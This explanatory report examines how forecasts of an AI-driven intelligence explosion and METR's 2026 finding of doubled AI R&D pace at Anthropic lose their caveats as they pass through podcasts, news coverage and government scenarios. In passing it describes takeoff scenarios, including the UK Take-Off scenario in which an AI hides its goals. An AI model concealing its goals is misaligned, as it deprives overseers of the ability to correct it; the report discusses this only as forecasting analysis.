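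Davidson and Houlden gave about a 20% chance of ten years of AI progress in one year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a century of technological progress in a decade was more likely than not. Both are tenfold accelerations, but the estimates are compatible because the first acceleration is harder to achieve. It is measured against AI's recent pace, which was already much faster than the pace of technology in general over the past century, the baseline for the second. It also has to happen within a year with chips held fixed, while the second can take place over ten years.

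A third, older claim is easy to confuse with these two. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI could compress "a decade of algorithmic progress" into a year or less. That covers only software, which Davidson and Houlden count as half of AI progress. His decade is therefore about five years of overall AI progress in their terms, and they would give that much progress in a year a probability somewhere between 20% and 60%.

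### Where "if" became "when"

MacAskill and Moorhouse's own organization, Forethought, stated their claim without its condition in the newsletter post *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Forethought asks readers to imagine all the developments they would expect by 2125 taking place in ten years, and continues: "This is in fact what we should expect to see." The paper uses the same thought experiment but concludes that advanced AI will *likely* have this effect. The word "likely" appears in the post a paragraph later, but the condition appears only as "once AI begin outshining human researchers", which treats the event as certain and leaves only its date open.

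On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill asked listeners to picture the same century of change "if it were now 2035". Someone who heard this in 2025 would naturally think of the next ten years, which the paper specifically rules out. The discussion of the evidence is headed "An intelligence explosion is not just plausible but likely".

The conversation was much more careful than the heading, which left out the doubts MacAskill raised. He volunteered that *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, did not share many of his views. He said that Davidson was "only 50/50" on whether a software feedback loop would sustain itself. He also said the acceleration might not come soon, because AI that can fully replace a scientist might be far away and because countries might act to slow progress, as they did with human cloning.

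One online bibliography contains both a good and a bad summary of this research. Its abstract of the podcast page, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (Wiblin, 2025), states that the acceleration "will compress centuries of potential technological advancement into mere years". This changes one century to several, a decade to "mere years", and "likely" to "will". The abstract of Davidson and Houlden's paper, which is labeled as AI-generated, keeps the 20% probability and notes that the result is sensitive to assumptions about the limits of software. The difference may arise because Davidson and Houlden put their probabilities in the opening summary, where anyone condensing the paper would find them, whereas "a century in a decade" is a memorable phrase that includes no probability.

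A blogger who reviewed MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper gave his own estimate, a 60% chance that a century's worth of growth would happen within a single decade at some point in the next few decades. This is an overall probability that already includes the chance that AI gets that far, so it is unrelated to Davidson and Houlden's 60%. The blogger also measured economic growth instead of technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse had avoided using economic growth as their measure, partly because a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did.

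*The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, a later blog post that cites MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, opens more confidently. It says that industry leaders, independent experts and "top forecasters" believe the world is "likely on track for an imminent intelligence explosion". The post uses "imminent" where the paper gives a decade or two, and its mention of forecasters is hard to reconcile with what MacAskill had said about superforecasters. Some forecasters may have changed their minds since, but the paper is not evidence that they did.

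Another podcast, Faster, Please!, kept the condition in the introduction to its interview with Davidson, *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. The host invited listeners to imagine what might happen "if AI becomes a super research assistant". But he was asking about the pace of scientific progress, while Davidson and Houlden had estimated the pace of AI progress. A listener could wrongly conclude that they had predicted a 60% chance of three years of progress in medicine or physics within one year. They also assumed AI more capable than an assistant, since their calculation starts only when AI can replace every researcher.

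In November 2026 Forethought was still presenting the intelligence explosion as a question, describing the episode with Davidson and Tillman as a discussion of whether AI "could" rapidly make itself smarter by improving its own algorithms, and what might stop it. One possible obstacle is that some of the most important advances, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help only at large scale, so AI researchers with small budgets for experiments might miss them. Davidson and Tillman also discussed why AI companies hold the data that would settle such questions, and the case for making it public.

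## METR's finding that Anthropic's AI progress has doubled in pace

From August to October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR staff access to some internal records so that they could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade automatically.

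METR had measured the pace of Anthropic's AI progress and published no forecasts for future models. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own opinion.

### What METR measured

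A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how much employees used AI. Most of the numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's estimate of "about twice" is a separate, broader judgment that also draws on evidence METR could not publish.

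| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About 2 times | METR's overall judgment of the pace in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Values for that pace that would not surprise METR |
| 1.9 times | The speed-up in AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% confidence interval for the AECI speed-up |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The AECI speed-up under other choices of analysis |
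| 1.4 times | The AECI speed-up with models from all developers included |
| About 80% | METR's guess at how much of the current speed-up is due to AI |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the scores, so the 1.4 can lie outside it. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did.

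The 80% is easy to misquote because it is a share of the *speed-up*, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI accounts for roughly 40% of current progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. But it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

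Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Because METR also relied on this evidence, a flaw in the published graph would not refute its conclusion, but outsiders have to trust its reading of the redacted material. To help them decide whether to do so, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

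A reader, dprkay, redrew the published graph several ways with the help of an AI model to see what else it could support (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The points also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier pace. dprkay guessed that the pace had reached about twice the old one only recently, after being closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Hiring could explain part of the rise, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it. The scores could also be noise that happens to match what people expected.

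A one-time jump brings AI closer to any later milestone but, unlike a steeper slope, doesn't make progress faster afterward.

### Just under two

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's contribution as a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the speed-up might plausibly have passed two already. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Although 1.97 is less than two, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

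The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to recognizing "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" once overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, and the "dramatically" in her title echoes the policy's wording. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then.

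### What the coverage kept

The Associated Press covered METR's report the day it came out. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, begin by saying that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year ago. They mention the limit to well-specified tasks in the seventh paragraph. They also mention the redactions, the disagreements within METR's team and several reasons why METR might be overstating the speed-up. But they give no numerical range, so a reader would learn that METR was uncertain but not whether the true figure might be 1.9 or 1.1.

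Outlets that republish a wire story can omit more of it. The summary line on Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) repeats only the story's first sentence. Someone who saw only that line in a search result would not know that the finding applies to one kind of task.

EconoTimes' short report, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), keeps almost all the details. Its headline limits the finding to "benchmark progress", and the article gives the confidence interval, the range across methods and the range that would not surprise METR, and mentions the redactions. It omits the 1.4 figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a three-paragraph newsletter item, includes that figure but omits the confidence interval. The Associated Press story is more than twice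 as long as either, so lack of space does not explain its omissions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote for readers who follow AI closely, and made a different kind of mistake. In his opening conclusions, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels the range from 1.3 to 3 a "CI", or confidence interval. That makes METR's informal judgment look like the result of a statistical calculation. The actual confidence interval is narrower and describes the benchmark index alone. (The "RSI" in his title is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself.)

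| Retelling | Limit to well-specified tasks | Numerical range | AI's share of the speed-up | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Huamani | Yes, in the seventh paragraph | No | "Much of the reason" | Yes, but not how much |
| Scripps News, headline and summary line | No | No | No | No |
| EconoTimes | Yes | 1.5–2.8, 1.1–2.9 and 1.3–3 | About 80% | Yes, most of the key evidence |
| Lorica | Yes | 1.1–2.9, and 1.4 with other developers | About 80%, tentative | Yes, much of the key evidence |
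| Bot Mutiny | Yes | All of METR's published ranges | About 80% | Yes, most of the key evidence |
| Mowshowitz, opening conclusions | No | 1.3–3, mislabeled | "A majority" | Yes |

The rewording that matters most for forecasts is about bottlenecks. METR saw no *evidence* of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and its analysis of several specific bottlenecks was redacted. Lorica wrote that METR had found "no obvious bottlenecks" over the next year, which is close. Chan and Huamani wrote that the researchers found that there were no bottlenecks holding Anthropic back, which gives readers much more reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

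Reports also differ on which earlier period Anthropic's pace is compared with. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the Associated Press wrote "a year ago" and Cotra "the previous twelve months". These baselines are nearly equivalent if the pace was steady throughout. An earlier baseline would probably have made the speed-up look larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score by any developer on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline begins only a month before that change, so its "old pace" is already almost twice the pace of 2023.

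### From a pace to a duration

A duration needs a distance as well as a speed, and METR measured only the speed. Suppose that some milestone is six years away at the old pace. Nobody has measured that distance for superintelligence or for full automation, so the six is invented. The time to reach the milestone is then:

| Pace from now on | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The old pace | 6 years |
| 1.3 times the old pace | 4.6 years |
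| Twice the old pace | 3 years |
| 3 times the old pace | 2 years |
| Twice the old pace at first, doubling again every year | 1.6 years |

All but the last row are simple division. In the last row, the pace after *t* years is 2 × 2^*t*, so the total progress by then is

2 × (2^*t* − 1) / ln 2

and this reaches six when *t* is about 1.6.

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If the pace then stays constant, six years' worth of progress takes 4.6 years at the low figure and two years at the high one. If the pace doubles every year, the gap narrows, and the same progress takes 2.1 years from a start of 1.3 and 1.3 years from a start of 3. Whether METR's figure should have been 1.3 or 3 therefore hardly matters to someone who is sure that the acceleration compounds, but for everyone else the main question is whether it does.

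METR's graph shows that the pace rose once, over about a year, which isn't enough to tell whether more doublings will follow. In Epoch AI's data, the pace had already nearly doubled in 2024. METR could still describe the following year and a half with a single rate, which suggests that one doubling need not lead straight to another. But two near-doublings in about two years could also be the start of a compounding process.

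### Cotra's extrapolation

To explain why she expects compounding, Cotra first calculates how much AI is already helping researchers. She argues that it must be making their work far more than twice as fast.

Better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute, so if they alone sped up, they must have sped up by more than the total did. When algorithms and training compute each contribute half of normal progress, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast:

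½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2

Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which output grows with the square root of labor if computing power stays fixed. Under this assumption, AI would have to multiply labor by 4 to 9 to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra chips.

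Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. She estimates that after several months of this, AI may be multiplying labor by about ten. She compares that to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside, which is more useful than having nine extra colleagues. If AI keeps improving, it will speed researchers up further, and they will improve AI faster still.

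She calls the tenfold figure "very uncertain" and says that it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. The arithmetic shows why. With equal shares, a speed-up of *m* in overall progress requires labor to grow by a factor of (2*m* − 1)², even before the adjustment for harder ideas:

- At METR's central 2, labor grows ninefold.
- If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, *m* is 1.8 and labor grows about sevenfold.
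- At 1.4, the figure with all developers' models, labor grows about threefold.
- At 1.3 and 3, the values that would not surprise METR, it grows 2.6-fold and 25-fold.

The top of the range goes from a little over twice the bottom to almost ten times the bottom. Cotra found some support for her figure in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who she says put their own speed-up at about 12. EconoTimes reports that the same polls included estimates "as high as" 12. METR gave the polls little weight because employees had answered without much thought.

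"Within a year" also depends on how far away superintelligence is. Starting from twice the old pace, AI would make this much progress in the next twelve months, measured in years at the old pace:

| How the pace changes | Progress in one year |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2 years' worth |
| Doubles every year | 2.9 years' worth |
| Doubles every six months | 4.3 years' worth |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 years' worth |

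These are illustrations, not Cotra's own calculation. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year must believe either that it was less than three years away at the old pace or that the pace will double more than once in the coming year. Neither belief follows from METR's measurement alone.

Cotra's subtitle includes the condition "if acceleration compounds" and the word "naive". She also wrote that she had not seen the unredacted report. In his post of 9 November, Mowshowitz wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might arrive in under a year. He kept the word "naive" but not the condition about compounding. His endpoint is also different, since AI that can improve itself without people could appear some time before superintelligence.

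### When automation comes and what follows it

The AI Futures Project used METR's rate in its November forecast, and other commentators also gave shorter timelines that month. The most visible change of mind came on 13 November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

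Patel said that change had taken place over three months, and METR's report was eight days old, so it can't explain most of the change. A major reason was how quickly AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Patel argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because developers care much more about whether a new method works than about why. That argument weakens the objection that METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks, since much of AI research might consist of such tasks. When citing METR's doubling, Patel included that limit but gave no range and did not mention the redactions.

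Some readers objected that this did not match their experience. The first objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) comes from someone who uses AI at work every day and sees no such speed-up. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A speed-up on tasks with clear answers can be real even if people in an ordinary office don't notice it.

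In his post of 18 November, Mowshowitz warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and asked why anyone's forecast should be so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. AI companies had been describing a similar speed-up for months, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. He thought many people were revising their forecasts because they had not taken such statements seriously earlier. If so, the size of their revisions reflects their earlier error more than the change in evidence in November.

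In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separated two questions that these reactions tended to combine. He asked whether AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and whether progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Only the second question concerns the length of takeoff. Davidson considered METR's report strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

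For the second question he divided the feedback loop into three stages:

1. *Better AI provides more research labor.* Two years' worth of benchmark progress had produced far more labor than he expected, so he now thought this stage much stronger.
2. *More labor produces more effective research, even without more chips.* The doubling counts against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thought this stage only slightly stronger.
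3. *More research produces better AI.* If part of the speed-up came from progress simply being easier than before, each unit of research achieves more than he had thought. He considered this stage a bit stronger.

The third stage is a problem for skeptics who accept that progress has doubled but deny that AI caused it. They need another explanation, and the obvious one is that research has become more productive, which also makes an explosion more likely. Davidson allowed one exception, that Anthropic might have sharply increased other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments.

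The version Davidson had posted six days earlier did not include the exception, and it was less cautious in other ways. In it, he wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views and gave METR's claim as "no foreseeable bottlenecks". By 18 November he wrote only that the doubling "counts against" the most extreme of those views, and he explained that METR was not confident about bottlenecks and that Anthropic had redacted much of the analysis. Anyone who quoted the first version therefore attributed to him a firmer view than he held six days later.

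He concluded that an explosion "could still go either way", which made him less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. He added that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the pace did not keep increasing. In the example above, the pace could rise well above two and then stay there.

People who had seen the same report still disagreed at the end of the month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded the researcher Ege Erdil giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. That is compatible with his 20% estimate, but quoting only the median leaves out the chance he gave to a transition within about two years.

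## Takeoff estimates in government and institutional scenarios

Governments have to plan even though forecasters still disagree this much. Many officials, and the think tanks that advise them, use *scenarios*, contrasting stories about the future that are usually published without probabilities. Searches found no government or parliamentary document that quotes Davidson's three-year estimate, although one may exist. His model and *AI 2027* have influenced some institutional scenarios, but these mostly omit the takeoff durations.

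### A take-off with a date but no length

In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which contains five scenarios that departments can use to test their policies. The scenarios follow three paths, in which AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. "Taken off" means that progress has rapidly accelerated compared with current trends.

The scenario called Take-Off uses the term for a change of pace, not a passage between two levels of capability. In it, automated AI research leads to rapid self-improvement, and "from 2029 onwards" the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office gives no starting level and no duration. Subtracting the publication date from 2029 gives about two and a half years, which is close to Davidson's median, but that is a timeline measured from publication, and the acceleration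 could take up any part of it.

In the same scenario, AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. That description fits both a 2.5-fold acceleration (twenty years of breakthroughs in eight) and a 45-fold one (ninety years in two).

The office's discussion of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research cites a 2025 paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, which also worked on the scenarios. The reference list includes neither Davidson nor *AI 2027*. METR's time horizons are one of many sources, and the office warns that its faster scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark.

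All five scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. This design is sensible, but it means that any takeoff estimate in the scenarios assumes no UK intervention, and a summary could easily omit that assumption.

The office put likelihoods outside the scope of the project, and readers cannot infer them from its method. For the first set of scenarios, in 2023, officials took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative, so a scenario could be chosen because it was unusual.

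Take-Off also combines several claims, so it is less likely than rapid acceleration alone. It scores 5 out of 5 for capability but 1 each for security and global cooperation, so fast progress comes with an arms race and an AI that hides its goals. The most similar scenario in the earlier set scored 4 for safety.

The probability of a takeoff differs from the probability of the Take-Off scenario, because a takeoff could also happen in other scenarios. In Transformation Economy, AI progress merely continues until 2030, but the office warns that fully automating AI research could then suddenly produce AI far better than experts.

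When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, its staff treated high AI capability as "a baseline assumption rather than a variable". They kept three of the five scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows. They reasoned that the question for health care is how the system uses advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. That is reasonable for testing plans under demanding conditions. But anyone who sees only the health version will find no scenario in which AI progress slows, and will see Take-Off as one scenario in three rather than one in five.

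### Six months that nobody estimated

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, gave more specific dates in *The future of AI*, part of its 2025 project *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. In the take-off scenario, the leading American and Chinese companies have almost fully automated their AI research by the summer of 2028, and the Chinese company releases superintelligent agents around January 2029.

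The gap is about six months, but CFG doesn't state this duration or give a range for it. Like the year between automated coding and superintelligence in *AI 2027*, it comes from when the writers set two events in a story.

CFG does define a duration in a separate account of its methods, where a "discontinuous take-off" goes from 50% automation of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The team considered this among 25 factors but left it out of the nine they used to build the scenarios, because they thought it mainly affected the risk of misaligned AI. They kept a yes-or-no factor for whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times faster. A threefold speed-up therefore counts the same as a hundredfold one, which would leave governments much less time to respond.

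Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. They left out the case where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The share of scenarios that include misuse therefore doesn't indicate how likely misuse is. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, preferring to help policymakers appreciate each possibility.

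By one measure in the methods, CFG's most extreme scenario, take-off, started where forecasters expected AI to be. The measure is RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The best AI had scored 0.75 in 2024. CFG gave the scenario a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site. This match gives some indication of the scenario's likelihood, though its later years could still be very unlikely. Policymakers might have taken the scenario more seriously if they had known about the match.

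Davidson, Kokotajlo and Lifland all gave CFG feedback, and CFG used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for the size of training runs. CFG gives two different growth rates for training compute in the take-off scenario. In the scenario's assumptions, compute grows more than fivefold a year, while in the methods it grows 3.5-fold a year at first and then more slowly. Over three years, compute would grow more than 125-fold at the first rate and at most 43-fold at the second.

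### A capability model as an economic benchmark

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues model the US economy up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change, without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year. They write that this scenario is "best benchmarked against" research on growth driven by human-level AI, and give Davidson's model and *AI 2027* as two of the examples.

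This partly uses forecasts of capability as a benchmark for economic output. The comparison has some basis, because Davidson's model also calculates economic growth. But his three years describe what AI could do, and Korinek and colleagues separate that from what people use it for. In their extreme scenario for 2030, AI could affect half of all tasks in the economy, and people use it for 60% of the work in those tasks:

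0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

Cognitive jobs make up 62.4% of employment in the model, so AI could affect about 80% of cognitive work (0.5 / 0.624) and actually affects about 48% (0.30 / 0.624). By Davidson's measure, takeoff would still be under way. The "extreme" scenario is milder than *AI 2027*, one of its own benchmarks, in which AI far exceeds people at everything about two years earlier.

Korinek and colleagues' model also lacks the feedback loop that drives both benchmarks, because they set the path of AI capability in advance. AI does help with research in the model, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They acknowledge that the model can't produce an explosive acceleration driven by research, and that it probably underestimates AI's effect on innovation. The 15.4% figure therefore neither confirms Davidson's estimate nor follows from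 it.

A reader could derive a takeoff duration of three and a half years from the paper. In its starting data for mid-2026, tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude account for about 22% of cognitive work, and in the extreme scenario the share reaches 80% at the start of 2030. The researchers chose the 80% and its date as inputs, so this duration is not a result comparable to Davidson's, although it looks like one. The 22% also includes tasks in which Claude only assists, counted at half weight, while Davidson's 20% counts only work that AI could readily automate.

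Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI and ran the answers through their model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question the model needed, the median result was output 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3%. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%, so the extreme scenario's 32% is well above what most respondents' answers implied. These figures show how widely people's expectations vary, not how likely each scenario is.

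AI capability is a poor guide to economic growth across these documents. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, AI beats experts at virtually everything, yet growth only returns to the levels of the post-war boom. Korinek and colleagues report 15.4% growth with less capable AI. Anyone using a takeoff model as an economic benchmark also needs assumptions about how fast people adopt AI, how much it raises productivity and how quickly businesses can add equipment.

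### Durations in other policy papers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible by 2030. The discussion of these scenarios gives no takeoff duration and describes "minimal empirical understanding" of what happens when AI automates AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic added some evidence nine months later.

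According to the same chapter, AI that matches doctors at diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years to reach widespread use. A hurried reader could mistake this for a takeoff estimate, but it is the time from capability to adoption.

One of its figures about the speed of progress seems to be wrong. The chapter puts improvements in the efficiency of algorithms at about threefold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to sixfold. It then states that at the upper bound, developers could get the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computing power by 2030. Sixfold a year for four years gives

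6⁴ ≈ 1,300

while a reduction of 10 to 100 times corresponds to about 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. A regulator who relied on the published figure would underestimate the fast case by a factor of at least 13.

The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*, a short summary of the assessment, keeps the idea of several paths to 2030 instead of replacing them with one figure. This is an advantage of scenarios, since four short labels are easier to copy accurately than a median with an interval and two conditions.

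Policy researchers outside government are more willing to give durations. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues give a conditional estimate of a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years. This is not an estimate of the time to reach superintelligence. They recommend that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. These recommendations don't depend on the exact number, and the first would help to show whether takeoff was more likely to last months or years.

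The best-known remark by a senior politician about *AI 2027* doesn't mention a takeoff duration either. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent podcast guests, meaning Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His remarks support the claim that he read *AI 2027*, but not that he endorsed its dates.

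### Planning without probabilities

The Government Office for Science argues that even the range of possible outcomes from AI is unknown, and that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this uncertainty. Scenarios let officials check whether a plan would still work in each future. They can see, for example, that a retraining program would fail if AI replaced office workers quickly, without having to agree on how likely that is. A published probability might also look more precise than it is. Davidson called his own probabilities "not robust", but people could cite a government figure of 20% for years without any such warning.

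The argument about data is overstated. Korinek and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, but they expect measurements of AI use and productivity to show which scenario is happening, perhaps within a year or two. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week in response to METR's measurements at Anthropic.

Officials also have to decide how much to spend on each possibility. Suppose that preparing for a fast takeoff costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage if one happened. The preparation is worth its cost if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 5% (100 / 2,000). Officials don't need a precise forecast, but they do need to judge whether the probability is above 5%, and a set of scenarios doesn't help them do that.

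Readers may also supply probabilities of their own. The simplest guess is that all the scenarios in a set are equally likely, which gives the following chances for the fastest one:

| Source | AI in the fastest scenario | Date | Takeoff duration | Economic growth | Chance if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | From 2029 | Not given | Post-war boom levels | 20% |
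| CFG | Superintelligent agents | About January 2029 | About six months from nearly automated AI research, implied by the dates | Double digits in the early 2030s, in one ending | 20% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | 2030 | Not given | Not given | 25% |
| Korinek and colleagues | Could affect about 80% of cognitive work | Start of 2030 | Not given | 15.4% a year | 33% |

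The scenarios describe different events, but their percentages differ only because the groups wrote different numbers of scenarios. In the health department's version, the figure for Take-Off would rise from 20% to 33% without any new evidence about AI.

Details can also make a scenario seem likely. CFG's take-off story has named companies, a release date for each major AI system and a superintelligence called Pantheon. These are easier to remember than a sentence about likelihoods in the methods. Both organizations do make some judgments of likelihood. CFG calls futures without major disruption "unlikely", and the UK's chief scientific adviser writes that the scenarios are not predictions, yet hopes that departments will use them as a "shared baseline".

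A takeoff scenario can appear in several documents without several groups having independently found it plausible. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD analysis, also contributed to CFG's scenarios and advised the Government Office for Science. CFG treated the UK's earlier scenarios as support for its method.

The UK office could have addressed some of these problems with little extra work. Its experts had already voted on which scenarios were the most diverse and informative. The office could also have asked them how likely each scenario was and published the full spread of answers, so that readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

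## What experiments show about lost caveats and misread forecasts

The retellings described so far are individual cases, so they show how a median can lose its range and conditions before it reaches a headline, but not how often that happens or who is usually responsible. Researchers in other fields have measured this in large samples and tested how readers interpret probabilities, ranges and conditional results. None of the experiments below used a takeoff forecast, so they don't show what share of readers misunderstand one, but several concern wording that takeoff forecasters also use.

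### Exaggeration in the press release

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tried to find where caveats disappear between health research and the news. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, they compared 462 press releases about health-related studies, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and 668 news stories.

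They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice than in the paper, stronger claims about cause and effect, and conclusions about people from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-step scale, where "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is stronger than saying wine is associated with cancer and weaker than saying it increases the risk.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
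|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| From animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press release, though journalists added some of their own. By a rough calculation from these figures, 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Scientists usually help write these releases and approve them, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible.

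The last column is easy to misquote. For causal claims, the odds of exaggeration in the news were 81 to 19 after an exaggerated release and 18 to 82 otherwise:

(81 / 19) / (18 / 82) ≈ 20

But 81% is only 4.5 times 18%, so a journalist who wrote that exaggerated releases make exaggerated news "20 times as likely" would overstate the result more than fourfold.

Exaggeration didn't clearly increase coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Caveats didn't clearly reduce coverage either. Of the releases with a caveat about cause and effect, 69% led to a story, compared with 51% of those without one, though few releases had such a caveat.

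This was an observational study, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. Some papers may be easy for any reader to exaggerate. Press officers may also have included caveats mainly when they already expected a lot of interest.

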